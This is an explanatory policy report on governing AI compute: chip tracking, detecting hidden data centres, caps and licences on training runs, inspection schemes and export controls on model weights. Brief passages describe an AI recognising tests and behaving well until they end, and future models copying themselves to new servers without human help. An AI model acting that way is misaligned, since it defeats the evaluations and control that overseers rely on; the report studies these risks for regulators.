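On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use Fleet Intelligence. The program identifies their chips and verifies where they are, so that the companies can show the results to US government auditors. Nvidia introduced it in 2025, and it covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about 2% of the 5.9 million AI chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026 alone.

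Nvidia's decision makes it hard to argue that tracking is impossible. The industry association's objection that it is "untested" still has some merit, because a program that works for customers who want to comply may fail against one who tampers with it. Before relying on the system, regulators could learn more by paying independent engineers to attack it.

In early December 2026, congressional leaders agreed to put the Chip Security Act, among other bills, into the pending defence bill. The act underwent few changes, according to people who spoke to Eastland for *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip. The chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect, which would bring something like Petrie's idea into American law.

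### How visible is a data centre?

Registers cover declared chips, and location checks cover chips equipped for them. The authorities also have to look for data centres whose owners want to keep them undeclared. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how well outsiders could find such sites at four sizes, from 100 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a large data centre needs a large cooling plant. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and could fit into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it would typically have rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of tall towers beside a fairly small building stands out.

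A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents draws about 1 megawatt and can use air-cooled chillers, which are long boxes on the roof or the ground, also found at hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container and needs only outdoor units like those that cool shops and offices. Packaged air-conditioning of this type serves 43% of American commercial buildings.

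| H100-equivalents | Electrical load | Cooling equipment | FLOP in about two months at theoretical peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Similar to a 10,000 site, but far more of it | 10^27 |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 10^26 |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 10^25 |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units | 10^24 |

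Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. Below that size, detection quickly becomes much harder, and a site with 100 has no distinctive appearance or power use. If operators try to hide their sites, outsiders cannot rule out undiscovered ones with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the larger size would be difficult to conceal.

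These limits matter because proposed agreements set their thresholds at very different levels. Two of the plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs above 10^27 FLOP. Finishing such a run quickly would take about 100,000 H100s, and observers would have a good chance of noticing the site. The strictest plan forbids runs above 10^24 FLOP and would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s. Satellites could not find clusters that small, so enforcement would depend almost entirely on knowing where the chips went. A patient violator with a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP in about 19 months at the cluster's theoretical peak, though it would take longer in practice.

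### Satellites, electricity and other signals

The 10,000 figure relies largely on a program that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to recognise data centres. In his sample, it found every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Four missed sites are too few to show exactly where detection fails. A perfect score above 10 megawatts could also be due to chance if the sample is small. A program that misses one in ten large data centres would still find all 20 in a sample about 12% of the time. The score also does not measure false alarms, which could be numerous in a search of a whole country. If a country had a million smaller commercial buildings and 3% had cooling towers, analysts would have 30,000 buildings to examine more closely.

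Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure comes from a single analysis of public information. They think it shows that sites of that size can be detected, but does not establish the smallest site that anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten also say that they under-investigated deliberate concealment, so their results for hidden sites are particularly uncertain.

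Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites and photograph a building from the side, but the pictures still show only the outside. They also need permission to enter the country's airspace, unless they fly secretly. Satellites can photograph any country without permission, which makes them more useful for a first search.

Electricity records offer another way to search. A data centre uses a lot of power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But cold stores, telephone exchanges and many factories also run around the clock. In the United States alone, officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts. Searching for smaller data centres also means checking many more sites. *Compute at Scale*, a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim that Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world has between 335 and 1,325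 data centres above 10 megawatts and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. The first range is probably too low, because the study lacks data on Chinese sites and on those that companies run for themselves.

Utilities would have to share their records, and a site that generates its own electricity may not appear in them. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that combining pictures with power records would narrow the search, because a site that looks ordinary may use an unusual amount of electricity. The combination may help less than two independent tests would, because some sites could raise a false alarm in both. A large hospital, for example, has both chillers and a steady load.

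External network traffic reveals little about training, since most of the data moves between chips inside the building. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions must be near the suspected site, so inspectors can use them to confirm a suspicion but not to search a country. The sensors may be most useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot see.

### Tracing chips to their owners

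Investigators can look for data centres, or they can use sales records to find out who bought the chips. Epoch AI has done both using public sources. According to figures that Koopmanschap and Barten gave in July 2026, Epoch's catalogue of large data centres accounts for about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, while its sales research traces 15.7 million (78%) to the companies that own them.

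| | Chips | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to an owning company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Attributed to China as a whole | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners, some of them unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |

Many of the chips in the last two rows probably belong to companies that a more thorough search could identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would remain unaccounted for, which gives a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is high, since a million H100s would be enough for ten clusters of 100,000 or a thousand clusters of 1,000.

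Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't guarantee knowing where it is, as Megaspeed's missing chips show. An error of just 1% in the traced group of 15.7 million chips would be 157,000 chips, which could matter. A government could do much better than Epoch AI, which can't demand records, by requiring sellers and owners to report.

### Tracking chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring both chips and data centres, but expect chip tracking to be more reliable because secret sites are hard to find and developers are learning to spread a training run over several data centres. A developer could then use many smaller sites instead of one large one, and they give the example of clusters with 5,000 chips each. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimates, such a site would draw about 5 megawatts, which is below the level at which Clymer's program worked, so a search for very large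 buildings could miss the whole project.

AI chips also come from far fewer sources than suitable buildings, which almost anyone with enough money can put up. The chips are more closely tied to the activity that governments want to control, because a building's owner may use it for something unrelated to AI.

Chip tracking can replace the search for undeclared data centres only if it covers nearly all chips. It does little about chips sold before tracking began, or those that a country makes for itself and doesn't report. Scher and Thiergart note that both inspections and on-chip checks depend on a secure supply chain, because inspections fail if smugglers can remove chips beforehand, and on-chip checks fail if factories leave out the required features. They suggest using export controls to keep AI chips in fewer countries, which would reduce the number of governments that have to cooperate.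 Countries that receive fewer chips would then have less reason to cooperate on anything else.

Finding older chips therefore still requires a search, even though searches become less effective as the clusters that matter get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten say progress may be easier in tracking new chips or monitoring known sites, so they do not conclude that researchers should concentrate on this weakness.

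### Inspectors, informants and whistleblowers

If inspectors can enter suspicious buildings, a remote search only has to produce a list of them, because a visitor can tell a cold store from a data centre within minutes. Six of the eight plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include challenge inspections, which let inspectors demand access to a place they suspect.

Inspecting every site on the list is practical only if the list is short. If inspectors could make 500 visits a year, they could cover all the data centres above 10 megawatts, at the upper estimate of 1,325, in less than three years. Covering those above 0.1 megawatts, at the upper estimate of 30,000, would take 60 years, not counting visits to the shops, hospitals and factories that resemble data centres from outside. Inspectors would therefore need tips to find small sites.

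*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes six layers of verification, some using technical devices and others relying on people. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposal combines on-site inspectors and challenge inspections with satellite and aerial images, signals intelligence, human sources and protection for whistleblowers. These methods fail for different reasons, so a technician could still report a site that electricity records might not reveal because its power supply is hidden.

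Scher and Thiergart consider whistleblower programmes and interviews likely to be effective. Both have strong precedents and can reveal many kinds of violation, including secret chip production and forbidden training. They can also provide details that a picture of a building cannot show, such as the customer's name and the purpose of the work.

The chance of a report depends strongly on how many people know, and the formula for sampling chips gives a rough estimate of it. If each of n people has an independent probability q of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one does so is:

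1 − (1 − q)^n

If each person who knows about a project has a 1% chance of reporting it, a project known to 200 people has an 87% chance of producing a report. The chance falls to 18% for 20 people and 5% for 5 people. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, engineers and guards, while a handful of people can run a container of 100 chips. Whistleblower reports therefore become less likely at the same small sizes where satellites stop being useful.

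These figures are invented, and a government can raise or lower q. A reward and a safe way to contact inspectors would raise it, while threats against employees' families, or a belief that the project protects the country, would lower it. People who work together also influence each other, so 200 loyal employees may give inspectors far fewer than 200 independent chances. A scheme for a state's secret project would have to let employees report to someone outside that state, and perhaps help them leave. Private interviews with many employees at a declared site offer some protection, because managers cannot easily tell who revealed something about an undeclared site.

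## Licensing or capping large training runs

After inspectors locate a data centre, they still have to find out what its chips are computing. How much they need to learn depends on the rule they are enforcing. A government can require developers to report large training runs, require them to get a licence before starting one, or ban runs above a certain size.

A developer breaks a reporting rule only by failing to report or giving false figures. Under a licence, inspectors also have to check that the developer is training the model it described. A cap requires less judgement, because inspectors only need to know how many operations were used to train a model, whatever its purpose. Several proposals combine these rules, requiring reports or licences above one threshold and banning training runs above a higher one.

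### What the law requires today

The EU's AI Act requires developers to disclose large training runs but lets them decide whether to train. A company that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must also test the model, reduce any serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues note in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) that the Commission can change the threshold without a full parliamentary vote.

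California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers developers who train models using more than 10^26 operations. Those who also earn more than $500 million a year must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties. Neither law requires developers to get permission before training a model.

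Disclosure laws can work with little detection as long as developers sell their models, because a company cannot easily deny having trained its best-known product. But outsiders cannot check the number of training operations it reports. A developer that trains a model in secret and uses it only internally could avoid disclosing it.

### How many chips a large run needs

In a real training run, chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, about 40% of its theoretical peak. With 10,000 chips, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes:

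10^25 / (10,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

A developer with 1,000 chips would need about 290 days for the same run, and one with 100,000 chips would need about three days. Because larger clusters finish sooner, some proposals limit a cluster's speed, in operations per second, as well as the total operations in a run.

### Proposals for licences and caps

Calls for licensing became prominent in 2023. In May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability, but Congress did not create a licence. In July, Anderljung and colleagues discussed licences for the most capable models in *Frontier AI Regulation*, alongside milder measures such as registration. *Taking control* (2023) recommended a worldwide ban on training above 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of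 ChatGPT. It also proposed that companies above some lower threshold be required to show evidence that their systems were safe.

Four more recent proposals give specific thresholds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets the strictest ones. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would both allow far larger runs. Koopmanschap and Barten list the thresholds from *A Narrow Path*.

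| Proposal | Report or licence above | Ban above | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | Not specified | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | Not fixed |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 FLOP (licence) | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | No more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP (licence) | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^17 FLOP per second, ban above 10^19 |
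| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^25 FLOP (report) | 10^27 FLOP | Report above 10^18 FLOP per second, ban above 10^20 |

Two of Koopmanschap and Barten's classifications are open to interpretation. They list the 10^25 threshold of Al Ramiah and colleagues as a ban, but the proposal mentions the figure as a possible ceiling that would trigger "higher scrutiny". They also class Aguirre's 10^25 threshold as part of a licensing system, but his main provisions require only a report at that level, and his licences depend on what a model can do.

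The thresholds of the proposed bans differ by a factor of up to 1,000 because their designers want to prevent different things. Aguirre's cap is a last safeguard against runaway superintelligence, and he relies on licences and legal liability to control lesser systems. He concedes that a compute limit would have to be quite low to prevent AI capable of severe social disruption. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and because better methods will make models of a given size more capable. Their cap would rule out new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, which they estimate took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. They compare the cap to the naval treaty of 1922, which required the great powers to scrap existing ships.

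The proposed agreement would in effect require a licence for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. The developer would submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only methods from an approved list. During the run, an international technical body could ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP, an amount ten H100s could complete in about 29 days, would need no approval.

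The limit of 16 H100-equivalents on unmonitored clusters helps enforce the training cap. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second each, 16 chips would take about five years to reach the cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### Can officials recognise a dangerous run?

A licence makes sense if officials can tell which applications to refuse. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit models by their abilities, but say nobody can confidently predict those abilities before training. An official who reads an application knows the planned data, methods and amount of compute, but has to guess what the model will be able to do.

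Cohen, Kolt and colleagues argued in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024, that tests cannot be trusted for sufficiently capable AI systems that plan over long periods. Such a system might recognise a test and behave well until it ended. They concluded that governments should ban these systems and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Because the ban covers one type of system, inspectors would have to know what a developer was building, which is harder to establish than the number of operations used in training.

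Supporters of licensing can reply that it would be useful even if officials cannot predict exactly what a model will be able to do. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit suggests that approval could depend on better protection against theft or more access for auditors. A common rule would also let companies spend more on safety without fearing that a rival would secretly skip the expense.

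A cap avoids the prediction problem but also blocks harmless projects above the limit. Scher and colleagues would therefore let the technical body exempt activities such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. Each exemption requires the kind of judgement the cap was meant to avoid, though officials may find it easier to assess a driving system than a general-purpose model.

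The argument for acting before training, through a licence or a cap, is much stronger than the argument for any particular threshold. Barnett points out that a government that deletes a dangerous model may be unable to prove to other governments that no copies remain. Controlling a finished model also means controlling the clusters that can run it, which are much smaller than those needed to train it.

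### Would licensing protect the largest companies?

Critics of licensing argue that it would entrench the companies that already dominate the industry. An established company has lawyers and safety staff to prepare an application, while a start-up may have to hire them. Officials would also depend on the industry for expertise, and companies that already had licences would benefit whenever a competitor was refused. Altman's support for licensing in 2023 did little to ease this concern, since OpenAI was well placed to obtain a licence.

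The usual reply is that a high threshold exempts companies too small to afford a run above it. The run of 10^25 FLOP in the example above uses about 7 million chip-hours. At $3 per chip-hour, computing alone would cost about $21 million, and a $1 million licence application would add about 5%. Large companies have not always welcomed regulation either. Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* that most of them opposed SB 1047, a Californian safety bill that he considers quite mild.

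This reply is convincing while large runs are expensive, but it weakens as training becomes more efficient. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a model that costs $21 million to train now would cost about $800,000 in three years. If the government then lowers its threshold to keep covering such models, the $1 million application will cost more than the training. If it keeps the threshold unchanged, small companies will remain exempt but will be able to build the models the government wanted to license.

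A cap can protect incumbents too. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, companies could keep using existing models, including those trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, but a newcomer could not lawfully train a model with that much compute. Incumbents would therefore keep their lead, though the limit on further training would stop them from extending it by much.

### What inspectors have to see inside a known cluster

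To enforce a licence or a cap, inspectors first have to distinguish training from ordinary use, in which a finished model answers questions or performs tasks. A model's weights change throughout training but not during ordinary use, and training usually involves much more traffic between chips. Inspectors who could see the weights at several moments, or measure the traffic, would have good evidence of which was happening.

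The distinction is less clear in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the software adjusts its weights based on the results. The attempts look much like ordinary use. Barnett warns that future methods may make the distinction even less clear.

If inspectors establish that a cluster is training a model, they still have to compare the training with what the developer declared. A developer could report a run of 10^24 FLOP and perform one of 10^25, or declare a medical model while training a general-purpose one. It could also declare one run truthfully and omit another on the same chips.

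### Stored weights and repeated training

Shavit's scheme addresses these problems by making chips keep evidence of their past work. It has four steps:

1. At random moments, a chip's firmware briefly stops the computation and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy, and saves it where the owner cannot change it.
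2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, containing the data, the settings and the weights at regular intervals.
3. An inspector chooses chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for tampering and reads the hashes. For each one, the owner must produce the matching weights and the transcript of the run that created them.
4. The inspector tests whether that transcript really leads to those weights, and then whether the run it describes was lawful.

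The copies have to be made at random moments because an owner who knew the schedule could load a harmless model just before each one. The hash prevents the owner from substituting other weights later. Each copied part contains millions or billions of numbers, which depend almost entirely on the data and settings. Shavit considers it plausible, though unproven, that it would be very difficult to invent a false training history that ended in the same numbers.

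Repeating a whole training run would use as much computing power as the original, and small differences between machines could still change the result. Inspectors can instead repeat selected stretches of the run, each from one set of saved weights to the next. This is much more likely to catch extensive falsification than a small deception. Suppose a transcript divides the run into 1,000 stretches and an inspector repeats 30 at random, using about 3% of the original computing power. The inspector has a 96% chance of choosing at least one falsified stretch if the owner falsified 100, but only a 14% chance if the owner falsified five.

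Developers would also want to keep their data and weights secret. Shavit proposes that they give inspectors hashes of the transcripts and that both sides run the tests together on secure equipment, so that inspectors never hold the originals.

Inspectors must check more chips to catch smaller training runs. Suppose each chip saves its weights about once every ten days, and inspectors want a 90% chance of finding evidence within 30 days of the end of a run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* calculates that, for an owner with 100,000 H100s, inspectors must check about 24,000 chips a year to catch a run the size of GPT-3 (about 3 × 10^23 FLOP), about 770 for a run of 10^25 FLOP, and 60 for one of about 10^26. These figures are for runs that reach twice the stated size, because weights saved before a run passes the limit are not evidence of a violation.

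Shavit estimates that catching training runs of 10^25 FLOP would take 232,000 checks a year in a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. If each inspector did 1,000 checks a year, this would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the IAEA had in 2021.

Lowering the threshold tenfold requires roughly ten times as many checks. By the same calculation, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would require about 2,300 inspectors. A limit of 10^22 FLOP would require about 230 million checks a year, or 23 for every chip, because one or two of these fast chips could finish such a run in a month. Occasional random inspections might be enough to enforce a high cap, but not the licence that Scher and colleagues propose. This helps explain why their agreement gathers chips into monitored sites and gives inspectors continuous access.

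Shavit's scheme also has a large gap, because its guarantee covers only the chips that an owner submits to monitoring. Scientists use AI chips for other demanding work, such as climate models, and he found no straightforward way for firmware to recognise training. Until someone solves this, he would exempt a share of chips from saving weights.

### What later work changes

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) puts more emphasis on accounting for everything a known site does. Checking a declared run shows that the developer told the truth about that run. To show that the developer did nothing else at the site, inspectors have to add up all the declared work and compare it with how much the site could have done.

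They could estimate that total with power meters and other sensors. Suppose they estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips performed about 10^26 useful operations in a month. If the estimate could be wrong by 10%, the owner could hide 10^25 operations in the error, enough for a run at the EU's threshold. The same percentage error at a site with 1,000 chips would hide only about 10^23. Baker and colleagues list estimating how efficiently a workload should run as an open research problem.

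They also propose devices outside the chip that would intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared work. Both sides of an agreement could examine the devices before installing them, so they would depend less on the security of the chip itself, which the owner holds and can tamper with indefinitely. Some versions could be added to existing chips, though the strongest would need new hardware around the chips.

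Baker and colleagues found a plausible approach to every difficulty they identified, including the risk that data could be designed to deceive inspectors who repeat only part of a run. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies. For now, a determined state could probably get around both the chips' own security features and the external devices. The proposal is also meant for work that uses thousands of chips for several months, so it gives little support to a rule that starts at 16 chips.

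Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about known sites. They argue that inspectors, cameras, sensors and repeated training would be enough, because the authorities could cut a site's power if doubts remained. Cutting the power would stop forbidden training, but as Barnett notes, it would also end the lawful and profitable use of the chips, so governments would probably hesitate to do it on suspicion alone.

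### Why a fixed threshold weakens

Barnett cites estimates that better training methods cut the operations needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The table shows how many chips it would take to match the original run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. The tenfold rate is an invented middle case.

| Yearly reduction | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
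| 3 times | 10,000 | 3,300 | 1,100 | 370 |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 60 times | 10,000 | 170 | 3 | Less than 1 |

Even the slowest rate has serious consequences. A site with 370 H100s would not stand out from ordinary commercial buildings, and a Chinese company could rent that many without reaching the threshold in the November 2026 rule. To keep covering models of the same ability, a law that began with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to lower it to about 4 × 10^23.

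The fastest rate is hard to take literally over three years, since a large model would not fit into a single chip's memory. The wide range of estimates still matters because a regulator who plans for a threefold reduction could find the threshold obsolete within a year. Progress may also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone saved as much compute as about two years of ordinary progress.

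Faster chips add to the problem. If each chip performs three times as many operations per second as an H100, about 120 of them can do the work of 370 H100s. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre expects caps to become harder to maintain for both reasons, and defends them mainly as a way to gain time.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts revise the threshold regularly. The panel would set a standard collection of tests and lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less compute than earlier models. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject such tests as the main trigger for a pause, because tests may miss unknown dangers, but consider them useful for measuring efficiency. This method depends on the panel knowing about the improved model. If a developer kept it secret, the panel would learn too late that the threshold needed to change.

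### Training across several sites

Developers used to need very fast connections between chips, which favoured keeping each training run in one building. According to Al Ramiah and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind showed in 2025 that training spread over distant machines could achieve comparable results with about a hundredth of the usual communication capacity. Limits on the cables inside a data centre are therefore likely to become less effective.

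The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would ban training runs that reach 10^24 FLOP. Ten clusters of 16 H100s could together reach that limit in about six months if the connections between them caused no delay. The hardware would cost about $5 million, based on the paper's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips. Using the clusters this way would be illegal, because the agreement treats chips that work together over a network as one cluster. But inspectors would still have to discover that ten small and apparently separate sites were cooperating.

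Barnett suggests several responses. Governments could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to fit a large model into each one. They could also lower the number of chips allowed without monitoring, or ask internet providers to look for the regular exchanges of data that distributed training produces. But skilled developers might disguise those exchanges, and a lower limit on chips would bring many more owners under inspection.

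### Longer reasoning after training

A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it work on a problem for longer. Recent reasoning models do this by writing out many intermediate steps before they answer. A cap on training does not count the compute used for these steps. A model that took 9 × 10^23 FLOP to train would comply with the limit of 10^24 FLOP, even if its owner then used far more compute to run it.

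Barnett considers this development a more speculative threat to thresholds, and sees a partial safeguard. If a model becomes dangerous only when it uses a great deal of compute, its owner will need a large cluster, which inspectors may already be watching. The inspectors would then have to monitor how people use models as well as how they train them. Aguirre's cap already extends beyond training, because it covers the compute that goes into a model's output and the speed at which the model runs. His limit of 10^20 FLOP per second corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their theoretical peak for 16-bit numbers.

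### Should a cap include limits on research?

A cap on compute might slow the algorithmic research that undermines the cap, since researchers need chips for their experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) calculated what share of past innovations researchers could have developed under various caps. It concluded that caps alone were unlikely to slow progress dramatically. Researchers under a cap could also use their allowance more efficiently or run their machines for longer.

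However, the compute used in such research is growing. If the trend continues, the typical innovation in 2028 will use about 1,000 H100s, and the typical innovation that needs significant compute will use about 10^24 FLOP. A cap at those levels might then slow progress, but it would have to cover a research group's total compute, because a group could run any number of small experiments under a cap on single training runs.

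Scher and colleagues therefore want to forbid some research directly, including work on more efficient general-purpose training. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and say they would keep the ban as narrow as possible. Barnett likewise thinks a government would need to limit some research to restrain AI for more than a few months. Others may think such restrictions go too far, since they would put scientists under surveillance for publishing ideas that also have harmless uses.

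Research is also much harder to detect than a large cluster. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so governments could interview them and notice if many disappeared into a secret project. But states might refuse to let inspectors question people in classified programmes. If AI systems learned to do the research, a secret project would need fewer of these people, and interviews would reveal less about it.

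## Controlling copies of model weights

A training run produces a file of model weights, whether officials approved the run or failed to notice it. The weights of a leading open-weight model take up about one terabyte. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours, and the copy works as well as the original.

Most of the methods for controlling chips fail against a file of model weights. The owner of a stolen chip can see that it is missing, but may not notice that a file has been copied, because the original is still there. Auditors can check a chip factory's output against the wafers and memory it used, but copying a file uses up no materials that they could check. Inspectors could keep a register of copies, but it would list only the ones that people had declared.

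A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, whereas inspectors can watch a country dilute its enriched uranium. Barnett calls proving deletion an unsolved problem, partly because ordinary training creates many copies, as developers spread the weights over many chips and save intermediate versions throughout the run. Even if tamper-proof logs recorded all of these copies, someone could extract the weights through a side channel, a physical signal such as a chip's power use that leaks information about what the chip is processing. The developer could do this far more easily than an outsider because it controls the building.

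### Many chips to train, few to run

A copied model has no effect until someone runs it, which takes hardware. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding a terabyte of weights takes at least 13 of them. Operators usually install these chips in servers of eight, so in practice they would use 16, far fewer than the 10,000 to 100,000 that Barnett estimates for training a frontier model.

Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would leave clusters of 16 H100s unmonitored because they train models so slowly. Such a cluster could still run a stolen model on the day it received the weights.

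Hardware still limits how widely a thief can use the model. A developer with 100,000 H100s could run about 6,000 copies at once, while a thief with 16 could run one. This limit matters for tasks that need many copies, such as attacking thousands of computer networks or carrying out a large research programme. It offers little protection if a few good answers are enough to cause harm, for example about how to make a weapon.

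Barnett concludes that governments should restrain dangerous models before training, because the number of things they have to control grows quickly afterwards:

| Where the model is | What a government would have to control |
|---|---|
| Not yet trained | Clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 chips |
| On the developer's servers | How the developer uses the model, and every way the weights could leave |
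| Shared with a few organisations | The same at each organisation, without proof that nobody has made further copies |
| Published or stolen | Any cluster of about 16 chips, anywhere |

Once a dangerous model exists, Barnett recommends at least monitoring how its developer runs it and watching for leaks, though someone may have taken the weights before the monitoring began. If the weights have spread, governments would have to supervise even small clusters. Inspectors could then look for forbidden work or check that the chips run only approved models. He rates both developing and releasing such a model as almost impossible to reverse, but losing track of chips as only difficult to reverse.

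Future models may also be able to rent computers and copy themselves to new servers without human help. Barnett cites a RAND report that considered responses as extreme as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might fail, because some data centres are shielded against such pulses.

The argument that control becomes harder after training is convincing, but it does not justify preventing every suspect model. Barnett's category of dangerous models is broad enough to include models that could substantially speed up AI research and harmless models that someone could make dangerous by modifying them. A government that applied it strictly would block many models without evidence that they could do serious harm.

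### The American licence for exporting weights

In January 2025, the United States introduced export controls on model weights as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes them as the first of their kind. In its announcement, BIS warned that advanced models could help malicious actors develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and conduct mass surveillance.

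The control appeared on the US export list as ECCN 4E091. It covered the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*. It did not necessarily cover the model's design or the software around it. An exporter needed a licence for every destination, with an exception for companies from a top tier of close allies, which included 18 countries according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. BIS would presume that it should refuse licences for almost everyone else.

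The rule also required a licence for weights trained in foreign data centres that used chips subject to US export controls (BIS, 2025). Fine-tuning or compressing such a model abroad did not exempt it.

There were three main exemptions:

- Published weights needed no licence.
- A closed model built on a published one was exempt if the additional training stayed within 10^25 operations or 10% of the training operations, whichever was higher.
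- A closed model was exempt if its training had used fewer operations than that of the largest published model.

The last exemption tied the American threshold to models published anywhere in the world. If a foreign company had published a model trained with 4 × 10^26 operations, American companies could have exported closed models trained with 3 × 10^26 without a licence. This makes sense if the two models have similar abilities, since foreign buyers could download the published one. But the number of training operations is only a rough guide to ability, so the exemption could have covered a more capable closed model trained with fewer operations.

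Because the control exempted published weights, a company could have posted its weights online for everyone, including people in Iceland, without a licence. Sending them only to one Icelandic laboratory would have required a licence, which BIS would have refused by default because Iceland was not in the group of close allies. *The Open Weight Paradox* quotes BIS's reasoning that the benefits of open-weight models "currently outweigh the risks", and calls the control largely symbolic because of its exemptions.

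At first, BIS did not believe that any existing model met the criteria for the control on model weights, though it expected the most advanced ones to do so soon. The control had a more immediate use in restricting cloud computing. BIS warned cloud companies that if they helped a customer from outside the allied group train a model that met the criteria, the customer might export the weights unlawfully. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* explains that this effectively stopped cloud companies from providing some training services to Chinese firms.

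Customs officers cannot see a file cross a border, so enforcement would have depended on companies' own logs, employees who reported violations, and the fear of penalties. Large American developers have lawyers and much to lose, so most would probably have applied for licences, but spies copying the weights would not have.

The Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the Diffusion Rule, so the control never got that far. Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule on rentals removed the licensing control on model weights, together with the provision on foreign-made weights. The US government extended its hardware licensing at the same time, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips.

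### The precedent of encryption software

The United States had tried to license the export of files before, with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only someone with the right key can read them. Until the 1990s, the government classed strong encryption software as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. In practice, companies could usually export only products with 40-bit keys, which have about a trillion possible values, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all.

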